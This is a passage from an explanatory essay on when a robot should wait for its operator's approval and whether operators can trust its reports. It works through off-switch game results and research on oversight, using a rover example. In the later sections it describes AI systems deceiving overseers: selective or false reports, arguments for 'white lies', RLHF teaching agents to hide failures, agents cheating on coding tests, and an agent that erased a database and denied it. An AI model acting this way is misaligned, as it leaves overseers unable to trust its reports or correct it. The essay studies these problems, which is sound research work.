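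6. **The camera's recalibration.** This has no effect on the route, so the rover can leave it in a log for the operator to request. If engineers had reason to doubt the calibration, it would belong with the assumptions in the third message.

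## Whether a better-informed robot should wait for the operator's approval

After the rover sends its messages about the ridge trip, it can leave immediately or wait for an answer. *Deference* means that the robot waits for the operator's approval instead of acting or switching itself off. Waiting lets the operator stop a harmful plan, but an operator with a poorer map might also stop a good one.

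### The original off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch. The robot is considering a single action, which it can take without consulting the person or propose and wait. It can also switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to maximise the value of the outcome to the person, but it is uncertain what that value is. Switching off has a value of zero.

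Suppose a rover could drill into a rock. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the scientists want the sample, which would be worth 40 points to them, and a 30 per cent chance that they want the surface left intact, in which case drilling would lose 60 points. Drilling at once averages 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 points. If the rover waits for approval, the scientists allow the drilling only when they want it, and the average is 0.7 × 40 = 28 points. Waiting gains 18 points because it avoids the expected loss from unwanted drilling, 0.3 × 60.

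When the person always chooses correctly, the gain from waiting over the robot's next best move is the smaller of two amounts: the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good (28 here) and the expected harm from the cases where it is bad (18). Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

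The result changes if people make mistakes. If the scientists chose wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting would average 28 − 46*e* points, which is more than drilling at once only if *e* is below about 39 per cent. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to wait for someone who might err. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

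Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If designers make it more uncertain than that, it becomes more willing to wait for approval but less able to choose well, and this loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The game suits questions about what the operator wants, because the operator knows the answer. On the ridge trip, the rover already knows what the operator wants. They disagree about the facts, and the rover has better information about those.

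### When each side has private information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Their game has four steps:

1. Chance determines the state of the world, and the robot and the operator each make a private observation of it.
2. The robot acts, waits or switches itself off.
3. If the robot waits, the operator approves the action or switches the robot off.
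4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

In the main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files from the operator's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the operator knows which. The code is either legacy code made for version 1.0 or modern code made for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores zero.

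| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the operator has to decide from the version alone. The code loses 1 point on average on version 1.0, so the operator refuses it there, but it gains 2 on average on version 2.0, so the operator approves it. The average result over all four combinations is a gain of 1 point.

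| How they decide | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant never waits | 0.5 |
| The assistant always waits | 1 |
| The assistant runs legacy code at once and waits with modern code | 1.75 |
| The assistant reports the type of code and then waits | 2 |

Waiting works badly for legacy code because the operator approves it on version 2.0, where it fails, and rejects it on version 1.0, where it would work. Running legacy code at once gains 1 point on average, while waiting loses half a point. For modern code, the operator decides correctly on both versions. Without messages, the assistant therefore does best by waiting only when the code is modern, even though the operator is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome as the assistant.

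Under this policy, an operator who knows the assistant's rule can also infer from a request for approval that the code in question is modern.

### Giving the decision to the side that knows more

One side's observations are *redundant* if they add nothing to what the other side's observations reveal about the state of the world. According to Proposition 4.3 of the paper, always waiting is among the best policies if the robot's observations are redundant, and never waiting is among the best if the operator's are. In either case, designers can leave the decision entirely to the side that knows everything the other knows, even if that side doesn't know the full state.

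A distant rover and its operator usually each have information that the other lacks and can't infer. For example, the rover may have sensor data about the sand under its wheels, while an engineer on Earth may have noticed in an old picture that the sample rack is cracked.

Messages can change this. If either side can report everything it has observed, the other can decide using both sets of observations. In the file example, the assistant could report the type of code and wait for the operator to decide, or the operator could report the version and let the assistant decide. Either way, the average is 2.

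In the rover's case, the messages listed in the previous section are enough for an engineer who knows about the crack to make the better decision. The engineer could instead tell the rover about the crack, which might take much less data. But operators may find it harder to explain to the rover why they prefer one rock to another, and the rover should usually wait when a decision depends on those reasons.

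The game fits an operator who doesn't know what the robot can do less easily than one who only has a poorer map. Garber and colleagues assume that both sides know which states are possible and how likely each is. But the rover's operator considers its true carrying capacity impossible, and neither requesting approval nor announcing the plan's steps can change that.

### Why the robot may ask a better-informed operator less often

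A robot should not always wait more often as its operator learns more. Garber and colleagues show this with a version of the file example that has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

| Payoff from running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the operator sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. The best policy is for the assistant to wait whichever type of code it has, and for the operator to approve only on version 2.0. This gives an average payoff of 1.

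Then the operator learns to tell version 1.0 from 1.1. The operator now does better to approve on version 1.1 as well, because type B gains 3 there and type A loses only 2. But waiting becomes less useful for type A, because the operator now approves it on version 1.1, where it does harm, and still refuses it on version 1.0, where it helps. The assistant does better to run type A at once and wait only with type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3. If the assistant still had to wait every time, the average would be 7/6, which is higher than before but lower than 4/3.

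Giving the robot less information can also make it wait for approval less often. In the longer version of their paper, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that fixes bugs. Its repairs always help a novice programmer but can harm an expert's code when there are few or some bugs. When the assistant can tell few, some and many bugs apart, it asks before repairing code with few or some bugs, and the average payoff is 11/6. If it can't tell some from many, it asks only when there are few, and the average payoff falls to 5/3. Removing sensors from a robot to make it more dependent on its operator could therefore have the opposite effect.

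Limited communication can have the same effect. In another of their examples, the robot makes one of three possible observations and the operator makes one of four. Without messages, the robot should always wait, which gives an average payoff of 7.5. With two possible messages, the best average rises to 9.75, and the robot can reach it by acting alone when it makes the third of its possible observations.

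Garber and colleagues present this as proof that a robot that can communicate more may defer less, but in their example deferring less only ties with always waiting, which also reaches 9.75 if the robot sends the same message after its first and third observations. Raising one contribution to the total, for the third observation, from 1 to 1.5 breaks the tie. Acting alone after that observation is then strictly better, and always waiting is still best without messages.

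Reducing what the operator can say may also make the robot wait less, but waiting less doesn't always mean taking more risks. In the paper's example, the robot switches itself off more often instead of acting alone.

In all these cases, better information never lowers the best payoff the two sides can achieve together, because they can always ignore the information. But it changes how they achieve that payoff, so how often a robot waits is a poor measure of how well it and its operator work together.

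### Misjudged requests, slow answers and repeated decisions

The guarantee about the best payoff holds only if the robot and the operator both follow the best pair of policies, which may be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly.

An operator may also decide from their own observations and ignore what the robot's request reveals. Giving the operator more information can then lower the average payoff. In one example, the average was 1/3 when the operator could distinguish three situations and approved only the first. It was 1/2 when the operator couldn't tell the first two apart and approved both, which let the robot choose when to ask. A robot could therefore gain by telling the operator less, so this problem is related to whether its reports are reliable.

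*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any pattern of beliefs and human error, whether a robot should wait depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. That paper also assumes that both sides start with the same known probabilities, which it acknowledges is unlikely in real applications.

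The robot and the operator also don't always share a payoff. Designers can give a robot the wrong picture of what the operator values or how well the operator chooses. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Carey that a robot with such errors may refuse correction even though its software is designed to serve the operator. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so the policy with the highest payoff isn't always the one people would choose.

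Both off-switch games also treat approval as free. With the earlier penalties of 1,000 points for a harmful plan and 50 for a stop, the gain from waiting instead of acting is

950*ph* − 50(1 − *p*)*f* − *d*

where *p* is the chance that the plan is harmful, *h* and *f* are the shares of harmful and good plans that the operator stops, and *d* is the loss from the delay. The table gives the gain before subtracting the delay.

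| Chance of harm | Operator stops 80% of harmful and 20% of good plans | Operator stops every plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4 | −30 |
| 10% | 67 | 50 |

At a 2 per cent risk, waiting for even the fairly accurate operator is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 5.4 points. If the operator stops everything that looks surprising, seeking approval is worse than acting without it, even if the answer arrives instantly.

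A model of a single decision also leaves out what the robot and the operator learn over time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a sequence of decisions. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent asks while the person is overseeing. As in the monitoring game described earlier, the person's attention is scarce, so constant oversight is wasteful.

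Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent gains by acting alone more often, doing so can't make the person worse off. One condition is that when either the agent or the person changes behaviour, that side's total payoff and a shared quantity must change by the same amount. Another is that asking must be a burden to the agent. They intend designers to set the rewards and penalties so that these conditions hold.

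In a simulated grid with lava, an agent learned to ask near danger, a simulated person learned to oversee there, and the pair avoided the lava completely. The person didn't know the agent's goal and chose at random among the moves that avoided lava, but could see where the lava was. An operator with an old map may know the goal perfectly but not know where the danger is, so the experiment doesn't show that asking this operator would help a better-informed robot.

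### The case for always waiting

A designer could require the robot to wait even when acting alone has the higher expected payoff. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this by giving an AI system five goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Send only true messages.
4. Avoid effects that are hard to reverse.
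5. Do the task well.

The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that in the partially observable game, a robot with these weights always waits when it can, whatever the robot or the operator has observed. So giving the operator more information can't make the robot defer less.

In the file example without messages, this rule lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. If the assistant can report the type of code, the average payoff is 2 and the rule does not reduce it. The assistant has a reason to send the report because doing so improves the task's outcome without breaking the higher rules. Mandatory waiting is therefore least wasteful when the robot can explain itself well.

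The strongest reason for the rule is that a robot uses its own model to calculate when it should act alone, and that model may be wrong. Suppose the assistant mislabels a fraction *e* of the code, in both directions. If it immediately runs the code it labels legacy and waits for approval on the rest, it averages 1.75 − 2*e*. If it always waits, it averages 1 whatever the error rate, because the operator decides from the version, not the label. Running the code labelled legacy without approval is therefore better as long as the assistant mislabels less than 37.5 per cent of the code.

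If a crash loses 1,000 points instead of 5, that limit falls to about 0.3 per cent. An assistant that treats its labels as perfect would keep acting alone well above that limit. The rule protects people from errors the robot can't detect, which matters more as the worst outcome becomes more serious.

But waiting helps only if the operator would catch the error. In the file example, the operator refuses on version 1.0 and so prevents every crash, but the rover's operator would approve the four direct crossings.

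Nayebi also proves that a system can always wait for approval and still do harm on average. To guarantee that the system does no harm on average, he assumes that the operator switches it off whenever stopping looks better given what they know, and that switching off is not itself harmful on average. An operator who stopped every plan would satisfy the first assumption. The guarantee limits failures to stop harmful plans but not unnecessary stops, so a robot that never does any useful work could still meet it.

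### When waiting is itself dangerous

The second assumption fails when a stopped robot is in danger or endangers others. Waymo cars waiting for answers at dark traffic lights added to the congestion, and a rover that stops on loose sand may begin to slide. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention when the agent acts alone, to represent situations where intervening would be impractical or impossible.

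Suppose the rover starts to slip on the ridge and could back away at once, a move with a 10 per cent chance of harm. According to the table above, approval from the fairly accurate operator would be worth 67 points if it came immediately. Suppose also that tipping over loses 1,000 points. If the rover has a 10 per cent chance of tipping over while it waits for an answer from Earth, the delay loses 100 points on average and the rover should back away. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the delay loses 10 points and the rover should wait. The two choices are equally good when the chance of tipping over is 6.7 per cent.

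The rover has to estimate that chance from its own model, which may be wrong. Operators can reduce this problem by approving emergency moves in advance. For example, they might allow the rover to retrace its last two metres whenever its wheels slip by more than a set amount, and require it to stop and report afterwards. The rover would still be following the operator's decision, though one made with older information. The operator could also check whether the rover had stayed within the limits on distance and slip, which prevent it from treating every surprise as an emergency.

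The ridge trip is not urgent, so the rover can send its messages and wait at the base. If the messages let the operator judge the trip perfectly, approval is worth the 19 points calculated earlier for a 2 per cent risk. Waiting is then worthwhile even with the longest delay, 48 minutes, as long as each minute of waiting loses less than about 0.4 points. This limit is lower if the operator might still stop a good trip.

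## Whether the operator can rely on the robot's own account

An operator who approves the ridge trip because of the rover's messages needs them to be correct and to include everything important. The messages can fail in three ways.

| Failure | What the rover reports | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report from a wrong model | It can carry both samples at once | The rack has cracked and holds one, but the rover's model still has a capacity of two |
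| True but selective report | There is sand on the direct route, it can carry both samples, and the ridge trip takes 90 minutes | All of this is true, but the rover's model also gives a 10 per cent chance of tipping over on the ridge |
| False report | A rockfall has closed the direct route | The rover's model has only sand there |

The first report matches the rover's model, but the model is wrong. Everything in the second is true, but it omits a 10 per cent risk, and the operator should stop a plan at 5 per cent. The third contradicts the rover's model. Better self-assessment can help with the first failure, but in the other two the rover's software already has the information the operator lacks.

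### Explanations that are false but persuasive

Model reconciliation prevents false reports by requiring every correction to bring the operator's model closer to the robot's. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, show why a designer might want to drop that rule. In their example, a rescuer takes a winding path through a damaged building because rubble blocks several passages, and a teammate with an old map asks why. A true explanation has to list all the rubble, but the false claim that one particular door is blocked would be enough to justify the path.

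The rover could save messages in the same way. Suppose the operator already knows its carrying capacity, and the sand lies in four patches that each add 10 minutes to a direct crossing. The rover would have to report three patches before the direct route, at 50 minutes, looked slower than the ridge, at 45. A single false report that a rockfall had blocked the direct route would have the same effect. But if the ridge later became impassable, the operator would think the rover was stranded, although it could still drive home in 60 minutes. The lie is also unnecessary, because "a direct crossing now takes 60 minutes" is true and just as short.

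Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online about such cases. Some imagined misleading a human teammate, some judged a robot that misled a human, and some imagined misleading a robot. About 60 per cent of those who imagined misleading a robot approved of the false explanation. When participants were told that the teammate would probably find out, support remained positive only if the teammate was a robot. People were much more comfortable with a true summary like the rover's 60-minute figure, even if the planner had not used it in its reasoning, and only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate opposed this.

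The case for letting a robot tell white lies depends on a shared goal, a slow communication link and a large benefit, such as saving lives. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) compare the ethics to those of doctors and their patients, but they leave the question open to debate and give no rule. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) quotes Kambhampati calling white lies "part of the societal lubricant" and asking when people would accept them from AI. Sreedharan and colleagues write that AI systems should not exploit people's mental models with intent to cause harm, which could still permit a well-meant lie.

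The case for lying to the operator for the greater good is weak when a robot is under oversight. The robot would use its own model to decide that the lie served the greater good, and the operator is there partly to catch errors in that model.

### Training a robot on the operator's approval

A robot may learn to mislead its operator even if nobody programs it to. In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score well. If the score is the operator's rating, the software learns to do what the operator rates highly. The rover's operator would rate four direct crossings highly and reject the ridge trip as impossible, so training on ratings made before departure would teach the rover to spend 240 minutes on a job it could do in 90.

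Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the general difficulty the *informed oversight problem* in 2016. An overseer who lacks information that the agent used to choose an action can't score that action properly. jessicat (2016) explains in *Informed oversight* that the score must accurately estimate the action's value even given what the agent knows. An overseer more intelligent than the agent may still be unable to do this. Suppose an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and shows only part of its solution. A more intelligent overseer may find other solutions and still not be able to tell whether this part belongs to a complete one. The overseer could inspect the agent's reasoning, but would need to understand how the agent works.

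Christiano suggested rewarding the agent for the overseer's approval and also for an informative explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that these two rewards can conflict. Suppose a full explanation earns 5 points, and the operator would rate the ridge trip 10 if the rover left out the risk of tipping over but 2 if it explained the risk. The rover then scores 10 by leaving out the risk and 7 by explaining it. It would score 11 with a different plan that the operator would rate 6 after a full explanation, whether or not that plan is the best way to do the job. The rewards therefore favour withholding the explanation or choosing a plan whose explanation pleases the operator.

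Saunders proposes two changes. The operator rates each action before reading its explanation, but with all earlier explanations in mind, and gives the second reward only for new information. The first time the rover proposes the dangerous ridge trip and explains it, it scores 10 for the action and 5 for the explanation. The next time, the operator knows about the risk, so the same proposal scores 2 and 0. The rover therefore gains by revealing the problem once and has no reason to do so again. The operator must still stop the first trip after reading the explanation, despite the high score.

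Saunders acknowledges that this fix has limits. Training becomes harder because the agent is rewarded only once for each type of explanation. The agent may also learn to carry out a deceptive strategy before it learns to explain that strategy. The method fails if an explanation doesn't help the overseer recognise similar cases.

Another proposal, Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, tries to deter hard-to-detect concealment with a large penalty. It assumes that designers can describe a set of advice that always includes something that would expose the concealment. If a check had only a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the penalty would have to be more than 99 times the gain. The agent must also understand how the penalty works.

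### When people see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of this training. People compare pairs of attempts at a task, and the software learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people see only part of each attempt, the software learns to produce what looks best to them.

Suppose the rover's attempts to load a sample succeed half the time, and each success scores 100 points. A failure loses 60 points if the rover reports it and 100 if it doesn't, because engineers then find the damage later. Attempts therefore average 20 points with fault messages on and zero with them off. With the messages off, an operator who sees no result can't tell whether the rover failed or never tried, and not trying scores zero. If the operator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden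 failure, they will count no result as a loss of only 20 points, and attempts will seem to average 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 points. Since that is more than the 20 points attempts average with the messages on, training teaches the rover to switch them off. To prevent this, the operator would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 60 per cent.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the best possible behaviour, it makes people overestimate the results by more on average, and it looks better to them. The opposite problem, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*, makes people underestimate the results by less than the best possible behaviour would, but the results are worse. For example, if the operator took silence as a bad sign, the rover might keep stopping to take accurate photographs of its samples and turn a 90-minute trip into a 120-minute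 one.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur if the state of the world fully determines what people see and the behaviour that looks best to them is not the best.

Designers can reduce the problem by modelling what people can see. In four small simulated cases, standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Sometimes people's feedback doesn't contain the information that training needs. If a successful loading looks the same whether fault messages are on or off, people's choices between successful attempts can't show which setting they prefer.

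The analysis also leaves out systems that report to people on their own performance. The problem could be worse for a robot that writes its own reports, because it has another way to influence its ratings.

### Why a robot with the same goal may hide something

A robot can have reasons other than approval ratings to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the person's goal but has to learn exactly what the person values. *Observation interference* means choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

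In one example, a person sees a list of available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work on the computer but can only remove entries from the list, so its best strategy is to hide the ones that won't work. Similarly, a rover that could not send text might remove the sandy direct route from its operator's menu. The operator could infer that the route was bad if they knew the rover's rule for removing routes, but otherwise they would have a less complete map.

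Emmons and colleagues show that a person who knows the assistant's strategy can form well-calibrated beliefs, although interference with what they observe may leave them less certain. If the assistant can send unlimited messages without using time or other resources, it always has an optimal strategy that doesn't involve interfering. But real messages take time to send and read, and people can misunderstand them.

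An assistant may also interfere to learn what a person prefers, by making a choice between two similar options look like a different choice that would reveal more about those preferences. A third reason to interfere is to prevent mistakes. Suppose one of two options is better by either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better option, and a long manual also gives the size of the difference. In the model of human error that Emmons and colleagues use, people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. With their settings, people average about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The gain is small, and a designer would need good evidence about human error before withholding information for this reason.

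The assistant has less reason to interfere when it knows nothing that the person doesn't. In another example, it installs software for an experiment, and logging is initially off. The installation works half the time. Running the experiment gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't, so without a log the person should skip the experiment and score zero. The assistant therefore switches logging on, so the person can run the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises the average score to half a point. In a similar task from Lang and colleagues, training on feedback taught the assistant to hide errors.

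### What has happened since

The evidence since then comes mainly from language models and software agents. Emmons and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2024 in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a case from practical use, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit erased a live database during a test project and then denied it.

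Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose a robot makes 100 kinds of reporting error and its operator can spot 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the robot becomes more accurate, but the operator can't spot any of the errors that remain. It would then be hard to estimate how many errors the operator was missing from how many they had caught in the past.

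The argument is about AI systems that do safety research, and it applies to a robot only if approval shapes the robot's behaviour. Approval doesn't shape the behaviour of a planner that searches a model written by engineers, unless someone adjusts the planner to please operators.

### Checks that do not rely on the robot's word

**Raw telemetry**, meaning sensor readings that the planning software has not interpreted or selected, can expose both omissions and inventions in the robot's account. Tilt readings might show that the rover had begun to slide on the ridge, and pictures of the direct route would show sand but no fallen rocks. If the rack has a load sensor, its readings can also reveal an error in the rover's model.

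Operators may still misread the data. Suppose the rover is carrying two samples and one falls out on the way home, so the load drops to the weight of one sample. An operator who thinks the rover can carry only one would see nothing wrong. On a slow link, the operator could request a few randomly chosen minutes of data after each trip, so that the planner could not predict which minutes the operator would check.

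**A second sensor or vehicle** can reveal errors in the robot's model of its surroundings as well as false reports about them. An orbital image could show whether a rockfall had happened, and another rover could photograph the cracked rack. But when two sources disagree, an operator with an old map may not know which to believe. Both sources can also miss the same thing, as they did with the loose soil at Summerland Trail.

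Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they fail for different reasons. If two sensors are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong at once 1 per cent of the time. If half of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as dust, both are wrong at once at least 5 per cent of the time. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern about combining results from AI systems with similar training.

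An operator can catch a wrong model by comparing predicted with actual progress, as the surprise index does on board a robot. The operator should get the rover's position from an independent source, such as an orbiter, because the rover could also report false progress. If a crossing predicted to take 45 minutes takes 70, an operator with a poor map still can't tell whether sand or a damaged wheel caused the delay.

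This check gives the operator little information about rare dangers. A rover with a 10 per cent chance of tipping over on each trip would complete five trips without an accident 59 per cent of the time. The check also reveals the cracked rack too late, and it can't expose the invented rockfall, because the rover never tries the direct route. Vague forecasts weaken the check, since a prediction of "one to three hours" would fit almost any trip.

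**Comparing the robot's behaviour with a plan it disclosed beforehand** can show that it isn't following the plan. *What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) works out how much a known plan helps someone who sees only part of a robot's behaviour. The observer starts with every sequence of actions and observations that fits what they have seen, then discards those that are impossible in the world or that the disclosed plan doesn't allow.

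The paper is about privacy, so it aims to limit what the observer learns. In its example, a wheelchair avoids occupied bedrooms, and an observer who knows its exact plan can work out which room a guest is in. An operator can use the same method for oversight. Suppose the rover's radio signal drops out once each time it crosses by the ridge. If the rover goes out and back that way once, the operator should see two interruptions. Seeing none would suggest that the rover took the direct route, and seeing three would suggest an extra crossing.

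The check is only as precise as the disclosed plan. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between observers who know the exact plan, a set of plans that includes it, only the goal, or nothing about the plan. If the rover discloses only that it will fetch both samples, any of its possible routes would pass the check. Even with an exact plan, the check can't show whether the plan is good. Four direct crossings would pass if the rover had announced them, and so would the ridge trip with its hidden 10 per cent risk.

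The operator's own errors can also cause a false alarm. An operator who believes the rover can carry only one sample will discard every sequence in which it loads two. A picture showing both samples in the rack then rules out the remaining sequences, so the rover seems to have broken its plan even though it followed it exactly. The operator has to correct the capacity figure before using this check, but can do so without relying on the rover's account. Engineers who loaded the rack before launch can confirm that it was built to hold two samples, although only newer evidence can show whether it still does.
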